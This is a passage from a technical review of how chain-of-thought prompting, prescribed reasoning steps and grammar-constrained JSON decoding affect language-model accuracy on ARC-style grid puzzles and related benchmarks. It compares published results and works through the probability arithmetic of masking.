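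Each model received each problem with four prompts. The direct prompt requested a JSON object with the answer and no explanation. The step-by-step prompt told the model to reason first and then return a JSON object with two fields, "reasoning" and "answer". The ReAct prompt told the model to alternate between labelled thoughts, actions and observations. The Tree of Thoughts prompt told it to imagine three experts who each write one step, share it, and drop out when they notice a mistake. All four prompts used the same demonstrations, which contained no worked reasoning.

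The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent. The ARC row covers only 14 models because the prompts were too long for the other two.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Direct | Step by step | ReAct | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid | 10.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| MiniARC | Transform a very small grid | 17.1 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| 1D-ARC | Transform a single row | 41.3 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
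| RAVEN | Complete a matrix of symbols | 17.3 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 | 35.3 | 31.6 |
| SCAN | Turn commands into action sequences | 62.8 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 51.3 |
| MiniSCAN | Translate between invented words | 20.9 | 17.2 | 15.7 | 15.4 |
| COGS | Translate sentences into a formal notation | 19.7 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| SALT | Translate English into an artificial language | 37.7 | 34.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 |

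Direct answering had the highest average on every dataset. Overall, it led step-by-step prompting by 5.1 points, ReAct by 8.0 and Tree of Thoughts by 9.6. Step-by-step prompting averaged about 25%, so the 5.1-point lead is a relative lead of 20%. On the four symbolic datasets (the three grid sets and RAVEN), the relative lead was 42%. RAVEN accounts for much of that, because step-by-step prompting more than halved scores there. On the three grid sets alone, the relative lead is about 30%.

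All 16 models did worse with step-by-step prompting on MiniARC, as did 13 of 16 on 1D-ARC and 12 of 14 on ARC. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of them on ARC, solved 112 of the 835 puzzles with written reasoning, compared with 144 when answering directly. The clearest exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1D-ARC, whose score rose from 8.7% to 14.4%. Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15 on COGS and List Function, and the gap between direct and step-by-step prompting widened as they added more.

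The step-by-step prompt also changed the format of the answer. The direct prompt produced a short JSON object, while the step-by-step prompt put several hundred tokens of reasoning into a JSON field, where a stray quotation mark or line break can make the whole object invalid. If the models solved as many ARC puzzles with reasoning as without, but a strict parser rejected a quarter of their correct replies, their average would fall from 10.0% to 7.5%, which is exactly the loss in the table. The published accuracies don't separate unreadable replies from wrong ones.

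At least one result, Mistral Small 3's score with ReAct, looks like a format failure. The model solved 47.5% of the 901 1D-ARC puzzles directly and 32.7% with step-by-step prompting, but none with ReAct. The ReAct prompt first specifies labelled lines of text and then requires JSON, and it seems unlikely that the model lost all its ability to solve the puzzles. Testing a prompt that allowed free-form reasoning before the answer would have shown how much of the loss came from the format.

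An earlier study found losses too, though less consistently. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) gave step-by-step prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the small open model Alpaca-LoRA. They compared results with and without these prompts on eight versions of tasks such as list functions and matrix puzzles. The comparison left out ARC, which was also in their benchmark and where GPT-4 solved 11.9% when answering directly. GPT-4 did worse with written steps on seven of the eight versions, by 0.3 to 11.8 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on four and worse on four.

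Gendron and colleagues concluded that prompt quality has little effect and that the models fail at recognising new patterns. GPT-4 lost an average of 4.2 points over the eight versions, more than this conclusion suggests and close to the 5.1 points that Zheng and colleagues measured two years later with other models.

### The distance between the demonstrations and the answer

Zheng and colleagues proposed two causes for the loss. One is that written reasoning puts the answer further from the demonstrations. With direct answering, the answer comes right after the solved pairs and the new input, so the model can continue the pattern. Several hundred tokens of reasoning interrupt that sequence.

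To test this, the researchers told six models to write irrelevant text before answering. The models recited one, two, four or eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer. The only exception was the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to write out the longer lists.

A second test kept the reasoning but moved it so that it no longer separated the demonstrations from the answer. The researchers collected each model's reasoning on a problem, had GPT-4o-mini delete the final answer, and placed the rest before the demonstrations. The model then had to answer directly. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting but still lower than with direct answering without supplied reasoning.

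Distance can't be the whole explanation. On MiniARC and COGS, sonnets and countdowns used as filler did less harm than real reasoning, even when they were longer, so something in the reasoning itself or its required format must have misled the models. The second test also has a confound. The researchers deleted the model's final answer, and where that answer was wrong, no longer being committed to it could by itself improve the result.

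The distance effect may matter less for large grids. A 20-by-20 test grid puts about 800 tokens between the demonstrations and the answer whatever the prompt, so a few hundred more matter less than they do on a tiny grid. Relative to direct prompting, step-by-step prompting lowered the models' scores by a quarter on ARC and two fifths on MiniARC, which fits this idea, but the two sets also differ in difficulty.

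### Finding the rule and applying it

The other proposed cause is that models are bad at putting the rule into words. Zheng and colleagues tested this on List Function and MiniSCAN, where they could compare a stated rule with the true one. In one request, a model saw the demonstrations and had to state the rule. In a separate request, it received the true rule and had to apply it to the test input. The two requests measure rule-finding and rule-application, the first two factors in the product that gives a measured score.

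For List Function, the models wrote their rules as Python functions, which the researchers ran on all the inputs. For MiniSCAN, the models described their rules in words, and another language model judged the descriptions. That model agreed with human judges 97% of the time.

On both datasets, models were worse at finding the rule than at applying it. On List Function, the share of problems on which they did both correctly was close to their step-by-step accuracy, as one would expect if a model first finds a rule and then uses it. On MiniSCAN, they did both correctly on 5.32% of problems but answered 16.65% correctly with step-by-step prompting. So at least two thirds of those correct answers came on problems where a model had failed to find the rule or to apply it when tested separately.

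Zheng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing explicit reasoning, in which a model states a rule and follows it, from implicit reasoning, in which it continues the pattern without stating a rule. They argue that a step-by-step reply mixes the two. The explicit reasoning is weak and introduces errors, and the added text puts the answer further from the demonstrations, which weakens the implicit reasoning. Direct answering avoids both problems because it relies on implicit reasoning alone.

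As evidence, they looked at the problems that models got right with step-by-step prompting. In some, the stated rule was wrong but the model also gave the right answer when it answered directly. In others, the stated rule was right but direct answering failed. The first group was 7.5 times as large as the second on List Function and 3.6 times as large on MiniSCAN.

These ratios support the explanation only indirectly. No one can observe the implicit route inside a step-by-step reply, so a correct direct answer from a separate run stands in for it. Direct answering was also more accurate overall, which biases the ratio in its favour. And a wrong rule sometimes gives the right answer by luck. In one of the paper's MiniSCAN examples, the word to translate is the same in every position, so a mistake about word order would not affect the answer.

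### What changed with reasoning models

Zheng and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main experiment because those models can't answer directly. In a smaller test on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN, they compared three reasoning models (o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B) with four ordinary models that answered directly. The best ordinary model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 28.4%, compared with 26.8% for the best reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens. The researchers concluded that long reasoning doesn't fully overcome the problem.

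The averages depend heavily on COGS, a language task on which o1-mini scored 10.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36.0%. On MiniARC, the only grid puzzles in the test, o1-mini solved 30.2% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 28.9%, while the best model that answered directly solved 27.5%. MiniARC has only 149 puzzles, so o1-mini's lead over that model is four puzzles, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

Later results on ARC itself are much clearer. GPT-4o solved 5% of ARC-AGI-1, and the best reasoning models now solve 98.5%. Zheng and colleagues used a different selection of ARC puzzles, but a gap this wide doesn't depend on the selection.

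This outcome fits the rule-finding explanation better than the distance explanation. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens between the demonstrations and its answer, so if distance alone seriously hurt performance, these models should do badly on ARC. They can also propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and try another, whereas the ordinary models in the experiment usually stated one rule and stayed with it. If weak rule-finding caused most of the loss, better rule-finding should turn it into a gain, as it has on ARC.

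*The Curse of CoT* is still good evidence about ordinary models that reason in a single pass, with the reservation about JSON. It may also apply to current models with reasoning switched off, but someone would have to rerun the comparison to find out. It no longer supports the claim that reasoning in general hurts performance on grid puzzles.

### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, tested the instruction to think step by step on 198 difficult science questions, with 25 runs per condition. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more from run to run. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer. The newsletter *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026) reports gains of 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini.

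An effect of this size would be hard to detect on ARC. Three percentage points amount to three or four of the 120 semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.2's scores moved by up to four points when Beger and colleagues repeated the same test. The result also may not carry over to puzzles in which the solver has to discover a rule, because the science questions are multiple-choice and test existing knowledge.

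*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites experiments on various cognitive psychology tasks in which step-by-step prompting significantly lowered the performance of reasoning models and, to a lesser extent, ordinary models.

The same guide recommends telling a reasoning model to "think hard". Some models set their own reasoning length and sometimes stop too early. In one example, ChatGPT-5 reasoned for less than five seconds when asked to count references and gave a wrong number, but in a new conversation it reasoned for about 400 seconds and counted correctly. This is a single anecdote, and the model reasoned longer without being told to. Still, it suggests that telling a model how much to reason could matter even when telling it to reason is redundant.

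Testers can usually set the amount of reasoning outside the prompt. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max, Google's Gemini has a similar thinking level, and open models offer the same control and often default to the highest setting. Raising o3 from low to medium effort added 12 points on ARC-AGI-1, about four times the gain from telling o3-mini to "think step by step" on the science questions. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the effort level is probably more important to report than the wording of the prompt.

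OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, also advises against chain-of-thought prompts, because these models already reason internally and the instruction can sometimes hinder them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. Older prompts often specify the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 such instructions can "narrow the model's search space". OpenAI also cautions that more effort can lead to overthinking when a task has conflicting instructions or no clear stopping point.

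Neither document reports measurements, so they show what OpenAI advises its customers but not how large the effect is. The advice covers business software as well as puzzles, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

### Prescribed steps on ARC-AGI-2

Land arrived at similar advice while building a solver for ARC-AGI-2 from commercial reasoning models. Some of Land's prompts told the model to identify the objects, describe the transformation and then apply it. Others named the stages, starting with "Step 1: Identify the pattern", or suggested common ARC ideas such as symmetry, rotation and colour mapping. Land also tried using one request to produce a hint and a second to solve the puzzle with it, making separate requests for objects, transformation and solution, and requiring the answer in a strict JSON format. All of these did worse than a plain prompt, and the system did worse on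 the hardest puzzles as prompts became more prescriptive.

The prompt that Land kept is short. It explains that each digit stands for a colour, tells the model to infer the transformation from the solved examples and apply it, and asks for an explanation as well as the completed grid. It doesn't prescribe any steps or an exact format for the grid, so the solver needs a parser that can read grids in different formats.

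Land calls the cause a "compliance tax". A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning, and following the template uses some of it. This is harmless on easy puzzles, where almost any approach works, but a hard puzzle may require an unusual idea, and the model instead completes every stage and returns a wrong grid.

If this explanation is right, and following the template uses up reasoning needed to solve the puzzle, a larger token budget should shrink the loss. No one seems to have tested this on ARC. A template can also do harm by pointing the model in the wrong direction. "Identify the objects" is a poor start for a puzzle whose rule concerns the symmetry of the whole grid, and a larger budget would not necessarily fix that. Land's main models already ran at high reasoning settings, which is some evidence that the loss came from bad directions rather than a simple shortage of tokens.

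Land's second explanation depends on the design of the solver. For each hard puzzle, the system collects 29 candidate answers and then has other model runs choose among them. If every candidate follows the same template, the candidates tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right. With eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%. If the template makes all eight attempts agree, the chance is still 20%. The template could therefore do serious damage to a system of this kind without making any single attempt less accurate.

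For a tester who gives each model one or two attempts, the loss of variety matters much less, and the main concern is the harm to each attempt. Land's observations don't separate the two effects. Land reports no scores for the discarded prompts and ran no controlled comparison. Land would still like to compare independent attempts with step-by-step refinement using equal computation, but doesn't list a test of the templates. The finished solver scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, on which Land had done no tuning, so a plain prompt is clearly good enough for a strong result, but how much a staged prompt would have lowered the score is unknown.

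Land did keep one instruction about reasoning. Four of the 29 candidates come from a prompt that encourages GPT-5.2 to reason more extensively before answering. Like "think hard", it doesn't specify how to reason.

### Handwritten worked examples

In the best-known counterexample, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024), an ordinary model reached 50% on a sample of 100 public ARC puzzles. The prompt contained several solved puzzles with careful handwritten reasoning in stages. Each example gave reasoning about the transformation, then about how to program it, and ended with the Python code. With the images, the prompt was about 30,000 tokens long.

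Greenblatt changed much else besides:

- GPT-4o wrote around 8,000 programs for each puzzle. Software ran them on the demonstrations, and a majority vote among the programs that passed chose the answers to submit.
- The prompt showed each grid as an image and in several text encodings, some of which listed the connected shapes or the cells that changed between input and output.
- Puzzles whose grids changed size got a different prompt from the others.
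- GPT-4o also saw the output of its 12 most promising programs and tried to correct them, with about 3,000 attempts per puzzle.

The post gives scores for successive versions:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Fourth prompt, with better encodings and other examples | 1,024 | 30% |
| Fourth prompt, more programs | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
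| All four prompts, plus corrections | About 8,000 | 50% |

Corrections account for 13 of the 25 points between the first row and the last, additional programs for about 7 and the improved prompt for 5. The standard error on 100 puzzles is about 5 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Every version included worked reasoning, so the table can't show how much the reasoning contributed, and Greenblatt had no figures for leaving it out. Greenblatt adds in a footnote that GPT-4o mostly didn't follow the examples closely, so the meticulous steps probably helped only a little.

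Greenblatt first compared the 50% score with an earlier system's record of 34%, but that record came from the private puzzles. Greenblatt amended the post after a commenter pointed out that the earlier system had scored 52% on the public ones.

Gendron and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the idea, putting solved problems with their programs into the prompt. They saw no real improvement, probably because they didn't sample thousands of programs for each problem. If a staged prompt leads to a correct program once in a thousand tries, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 8,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. Testing the programs on the demonstrations then filters out most of the wrong ones. The rules must be explicit so that software can run them, but the system can tolerate the weak rule-finding that hurt the models of Zheng and colleagues.

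Greenblatt's result therefore doesn't contradict Land's. GPT-4o had no trained reasoning procedure, so worked examples could supply one. Land's models already had one, which a template could only replace or interrupt. Neither developer ran the same system with and without the stages.

### Fixed stages that match the difficulty

Outside ARC, fixed stages have produced a large gain on at least one problem. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Without further instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in all 20 trials. With a ten-line prompt that told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, it answered correctly in 85% of trials. Jo argues that the prompt makes the model state the task before it reaches a conclusion, and that stating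 the task as washing the car makes it clear that the car must come along.

Jo then tested the four stages on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the ten-line prompt, the model was right in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. With the same four stages inside an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right 0% of the time with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to begin with its conclusion. In one reply, the model recommended walking and then worked through the four stages, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash.

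The experiments cover a single question, with the model's extended thinking switched off. The follow-up had no condition without the four stages, so Sonnet 4.6 might have answered correctly without them. An effect of order is still plausible for grid puzzles, because a model that has to write the output grid before the rule can't use the written rule to work out the grid. Swapping the "rule" and "output" fields in the sample prompt would create this problem.

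The car-wash stages worked because one of them covered what the model had overlooked. A tester can choose such a stage after seeing where a model goes wrong on one question. But Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to differ from one another, so a stage that helps with one puzzle, such as listing the objects, can be useless or misleading for the next.

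## Enforcing an output format while the model writes

Enforcing a format with software, instead of only requesting it in the prompt, prevents many unreadable answers. It can also change which answer the model gives, and a format that puts the answer first can leave an ordinary model no room to reason beforehand.

### Three ways to obtain a format

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared three common methods. The simplest is asking for the format in the prompt, which works with any model but doesn't guarantee that the output will follow the format.

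Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the format. OpenAI offers it to developers as a setting. According to OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs*, the older JSON mode ensures only that the reply is valid JSON, while Structured Outputs also makes it follow a schema, which describes the required fields and their types. JSON mode would allow {"answer": "a blue J"} as a reply to the mirror puzzle, but a schema can require a list of rows of whole numbers. Even then, the reply may be unusable if the model refuses the task or reaches its token limit before it finishes.

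In the third method, conversion, the model reasons and answers in ordinary text, and a second request turns the answer into JSON. Tam and colleagues found that this scored almost the same as ordinary text for most models. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, combined conversion with enforcement by having the model write a free draft and then a constrained answer with the draft in view. On school word problems, this raised a very small model's score to 39.0%, from 15.2% when it was constrained from the first token. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, fit the free text and the constrained answer into one reply by switching on the constraint only when the model reaches its answer.

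On a grid puzzle, converting a free-text answer to the fixed format means copying the grid again, which could introduce an error. Software can copy the grid exactly, but only if it can find the grid in the text.

### Constrained decoding, token by token

Constrained decoding starts from a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. If we ignore spaces, a grammar for ARC answers needs only three rules:

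```
grid  =  "[" row, then any number of ("," row), then "]"
row   =  "[" cell, then any number of ("," cell), then "]"
cell  =  0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9
```

When the tester supplies a JSON schema instead, the software builds the grammar from it. The software then repeats four operations until the answer is complete:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. A parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens after which a valid output is still possible.
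3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (masking).
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again (renormalising), and picks the next token from them.

Suppose a model is answering the mirror puzzle and has written [[0, 0, 3. These are invented probabilities for its next token:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After masking and renormalising |
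|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket (ends the row) | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 |
| Comma (adds another cell) | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 |
| Semicolon | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| "because" | 0.05 | No | 0 |

In general:

new probability of a token = p(token | text) × 1[token allowed] / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

The term 1[token allowed] equals one if the token is allowed and zero otherwise.

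The row in the example should have three cells, so the comma is a mistake, but the grammar allows it because rows can be any length. The grammar therefore also accepts grids with uneven rows. To exclude them, the tester would have to write a separate alternative for every width from 1 to 30. A grammar that allowed only three-by-three grids would be simpler, but it would reveal the size of the output, which is part of the solution.

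The second operation is the hardest to program because the model's tokens don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. A single token may contain a closing bracket and the comma after it, or only part of a field name. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this misalignment as the main source of complexity in such software. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) proved that two grammars that accept the same outputs always allow the same tokens, so how a tester writes the grammar can affect the speed but not the answers.

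The method needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that the method could not be used with OpenAI's models for this reason. Providers have since built it into their own services.

### Masking compared with waiting for a valid reply

A tester can also get only valid outputs by letting the model write replies freely and keeping the first valid one. This is equivalent to conditioning on the whole output being valid, and it gives different answers from masking.

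Suppose the "rule" field of an ARC answer may hold at most 100 characters. The model begins that field with either token A, which opens a long cell-by-cell description, or token B, which opens a short rule. The probability is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Without format enforcement, the model produces a valid reply 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

Masking doesn't change the first choice. The software allows both tokens because a valid reply can follow either one, so A keeps its 90% probability. The problem appears 100 characters later, when the software allows only the closing quotation mark. The model then has to stop mid-description and write the grid after an incomplete rule.

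Now let the model write 1,000 free replies. About 900 start with A, and 9 of those are valid. About 100 start with B, and 90 of those are valid. Of the 99 valid replies, 9 start with A, so conditioning on the whole output gives A a probability of only 9%. The same calculation as a formula is:

P(token | text, output valid) = p(token | text) × P(output valid | text, token) / P(output valid | text)

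For A, this is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099 = 0.09. The only change from the masking formula is that each token's weight depends on how likely the model is to finish with a valid output, whereas masking gives a token full weight if a valid output is possible at all.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example with more paths. The model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1. These 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so 00000 should appear one time in 17. With masking it appears half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and then has only one way to continue.

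Exact conditioning during writing would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations at every step, which is not feasible for long outputs. Discarding invalid replies is exact but slow. In the A and B example, it takes about ten replies to get a valid one, and far more if the model rarely follows the format. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small program to estimate each token's chance of leading to a valid output, using information the parser already tracks. The results were roughly four to five times closer to the exact distribution than masking, on a standard measure, and took at most 1.25 times as long. They tested it on logical formulas and database queries, not on grids.

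### Which field comes first

Enforcement can also fix the order in which the model writes the fields. Here are two valid answers to the mirror puzzle:

```
{"grid": [[0, 0, 3], [0, 0, 3], [0, 3, 3]],
 "rule": "Mirror the grid from left to right."}

{"rule": "Mirror the grid from left to right.",
 "grid": [[0, 0, 3], [0, 0, 3], [0, 3, 3]]}
```

A program that reads the JSON treats the object the same whether the grid or the rule comes first, but the order changes the test for an ordinary model. If the software enforces the grid first, the model writes the opening brace, the word "grid" and two brackets, and its next token is already the top-left cell of the answer. The grammar prevents it from writing any reasoning before that, so the tester has imposed direct answering, and the rule comes too late to help. If the rule comes first, the model can at least state a rule and then use it. If the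 prompt only requests the format, a model may still break it by reasoning before the JSON, and a lenient parser will accept the answer.

In experiments by Tam and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of four names. In JSON mode, it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, and it scored far lower than when the prompt requested JSON without enforcing it.

The order of fields can change without the tester noticing. According to documentation quoted in a developer's question on Google's forum, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, OpenAI's models wrote fields in the order of the schema, while Google's Gemini service sorted them alphabetically by default. Alphabetical order puts "grid" and "output" before "rule", so the same schema could make an OpenAI model state the rule first and a Gemini model give the answer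 first. In November 2025, Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced that the service now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Gemini scores from before that date may still reflect the alphabetical order.

A schema with no reasoning field has the same problem as one that puts the grid first. Reddy and colleagues illustrate the harm of constrained decoding with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. A model restricted to an "answer" field gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, while a model that first wrote a free draft correctly gave 14. The restricted model had nowhere to write the intermediate step, so the missing reasoning field may explain its error better than the masking does.

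For reasoning models, the order matters less. The documentation page *OpenAI Chat Completion Structured Outputs With Reasoning* for the vLLM server software explains that the schema applies only to the final output, not to the thinking before it. A reasoning model may have found the rule and drafted the whole grid before it writes the opening brace. The order could still matter if the model has to work out part of a large grid while writing it.

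Putting reasoning first doesn't always help ordinary models either. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, added a "thinking" field before the answer field in a reading-comprehension test, and all 11 models did worse. Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 63.2% to 36.8%. The questions ask for a phrase from a given passage, so they require little reasoning. The main version of the test also capped replies at 64 tokens. If that cap applied here too, the reasoning may have used up the space for the answer.

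### The dispute of 2024

Tam and colleagues started the argument over whether enforced formats make models worse at reasoning. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on school word problems (GSM8K), the last-letter task and tracking shuffled objects. Models generally scored lower on these tasks under stricter formats, and usually lowest in JSON mode. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, models often scored at least as high in JSON mode as in free text. Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions hurt reasoning but can help when they narrow the possible answers.

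The reply came from .txt, a company that sells structured generation, its name for constrained decoding. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, made three main objections:

- **Unequal prompts.** The free-text prompt for the last-letter task described the required answer. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model only that it "must use the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields.
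- **The wrong target.** JSON mode is not the same as strict constrained decoding, although Tam and colleagues had assumed that the two were similar.
- **A flawed answer parser.** Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers and called this a "perfect" parser. On one set of recorded replies, it gave a score of 57%. A strict search pattern gave 35% and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%, with no change to the replies.

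Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with a clearer prompt that showed the required fields and a solved example. Enforcing the format raised scores slightly on all three, though the company has a commercial interest in this result. The four-point gain on the last-letter test amounts to six of its 150 questions. Kurt also restricted answers on that test to exactly four letters, which prevents answers of the wrong length.

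Dylan Castillo, an independent developer, repeated the test in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024). Castillo points out that Kurt's unenforced prompts also asked for JSON on two of the tasks, so on those tasks Kurt had compared enforced JSON with requested JSON, not with free text. Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the unenforced version used ordinary text, and also tested GPT-4o-mini. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the accuracy, in per cent, without and then with an enforced format.

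| Test | Model | GSM8K | Last letters | Shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 94.6 / 91.7 | 83.1 / 86.1 | 82.9 / 81.8 |
| Kurt | Llama 3 8B | 77 / 78 | 73 / 77 | 41 / 44 |
| Castillo, three examples | Llama 3 8B | 80.0 / 79.5 | 74.0 / 78.0 | 42.7 / 43.9 |
| Castillo, no examples | GPT-4o-mini | 94.3 / 93.5 | 87.3 / 87.3 | 95.1 / 89.8 |
| Castillo, three examples | GPT-4o-mini | 93.9 / 93.0 | 92.0 / 93.3 | 92.7 / 65.9 |

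Castillo confirmed Kurt's result for Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o-mini, there was no clear difference on the first two tasks, but free text scored higher on shuffled objects, by 5 points without examples and 27 points with three. Adjusting the prompts further did not close the gap. So Kurt was right that Tam and colleagues had made unfair comparisons, but the drop in performance they described does occur with at least one model and task.

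None of the three papers tested models on grid puzzles. Tracking shuffled objects is perhaps the closest of their tasks to applying an ARC rule, since the model has to update a state in several steps, but the model doesn't have to find the rule itself.

### Lower confidence under a constraint

Schall and de Melo tested 11 open models of four to eight billion parameters and examined the models' probabilities to find the cause of such losses. On the reading-comprehension test, most instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) did worse when the software enforced JSON. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, fell from 81.1% to 73.7%. Some base models, which lack this training, did better. Llama 3 8B rose from 42.5% to 59.6%.

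The researchers then compared the probability of the first answer token in the two replies to questions that a model had answered correctly in free text but wrongly under the constraint. The probability was clearly lower under the constraint. They concluded that the grammar prevents the model from using the phrasing it would otherwise use and forces it to choose among options to which it assigns lower probability.

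The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a free reply often opens with a stock phrase such as "The answer is", whose first word is easy to predict, while the first token after the JSON field name is part of the answer and would be harder to predict even without a constraint. Second, the researchers examined only questions on which the constrained model had failed, and models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. A fairer test would compare the probability of the same answer word in both replies and include the questions on which both replies were correct.

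### When enforcement cannot lower the score

In October 2026, a theorem gave Kurt's side of the dispute a firmer basis. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt and the required format stay the same. The proof assumes that:

- the model has already written its reasoning, and the reasoning is the same with and without the mask;
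- the correct answer satisfies the grammar;
- the mask always leaves at least one token to which the model gives some probability.

The proof follows the correct answer token by token. The answer is valid, so the mask never removes its next token. The mask may remove competing tokens, and renormalising then raises the probability of the correct one. At every step, the correct token is therefore at least as likely as before, and so is the whole answer:

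P(correct answer, masked) = P(correct answer, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Here Z₁ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at the first step of the correct answer, Z₂ at the second, and so on to the last step T. None of them can exceed one, so dividing by them can't lower the probability of the correct answer. If a model writes the correct grid 50% of the time, and the allowed tokens have 80% of the probability at one step and all of it at the others, masking raises that chance to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The chance stays at 50% only if the mask never removes a token that the model might have written.

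The result also holds for a model that always picks its most probable token. If it answers correctly without the mask, each token of the answer was already the most probable, and removing other tokens doesn't change that.

The theorem is consistent with the example of tokens A and B, even though masking in that example pushed the model into replies it would rarely have written. The theorem and the example compare masking with different things. The table shows the share of correct answers in that example under two assumptions about which valid replies are correct.

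| Method | Only valid replies starting with A are correct | Only valid replies starting with B are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One free reply, scored as wrong if invalid | 0.9% | 9% |
| Masking | 90% | 10% |
| Free replies until one is valid | 9% | 91% |

Masking beats a single free reply in both columns, as the theorem requires. Waiting for a valid reply is much worse than masking in the first column and much better in the second, a comparison the theorem doesn't cover.

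Whether the theorem applies also depends on how the tester scores free replies. Suppose a model writes the right grid for 70% of puzzles when it replies freely, but puts a sentence before the JSON in a fifth of those correct replies. A strict parser rejects them, which lowers the score to 56%. With the format enforced, every reply can be parsed, but the model gets only 60% right because the forced opening makes it less accurate. Enforcement then scores four points higher than free writing with a strict parser and ten points lower than free writing with a lenient one. The comparison with the lenient parser breaks the theorem's condition on the grammar, because that parser accepts answers that the grammar forbids.

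In one extreme case, Schall and de Melo gave the base version of Mistral 7B an ordinary prompt that didn't mention JSON and enforced JSON anyway. It scored 4.6%, compared with 64.7% for free answers to ordinary prompts. Their scoring accepted any text that contained the right phrase, so many correct free answers were not valid under the grammar. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies the same kind of mismatch in programming tasks and finds that when the grammar matches the target, small models gain more from enforcement than large ones.

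Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, with built-in thinking switched off, on mathematics and last-letter tasks. The models either reasoned inside a JSON field or reasoned freely and then wrote a short JSON answer. The researchers compared a plain request, an enforced format, and an enforced format that also required an answer of exactly four letters. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of the models on the four-name task.

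| Model | Reasoning in JSON: request | Format enforced | Four letters enforced | Free reasoning, JSON answer: request | Format enforced | Four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
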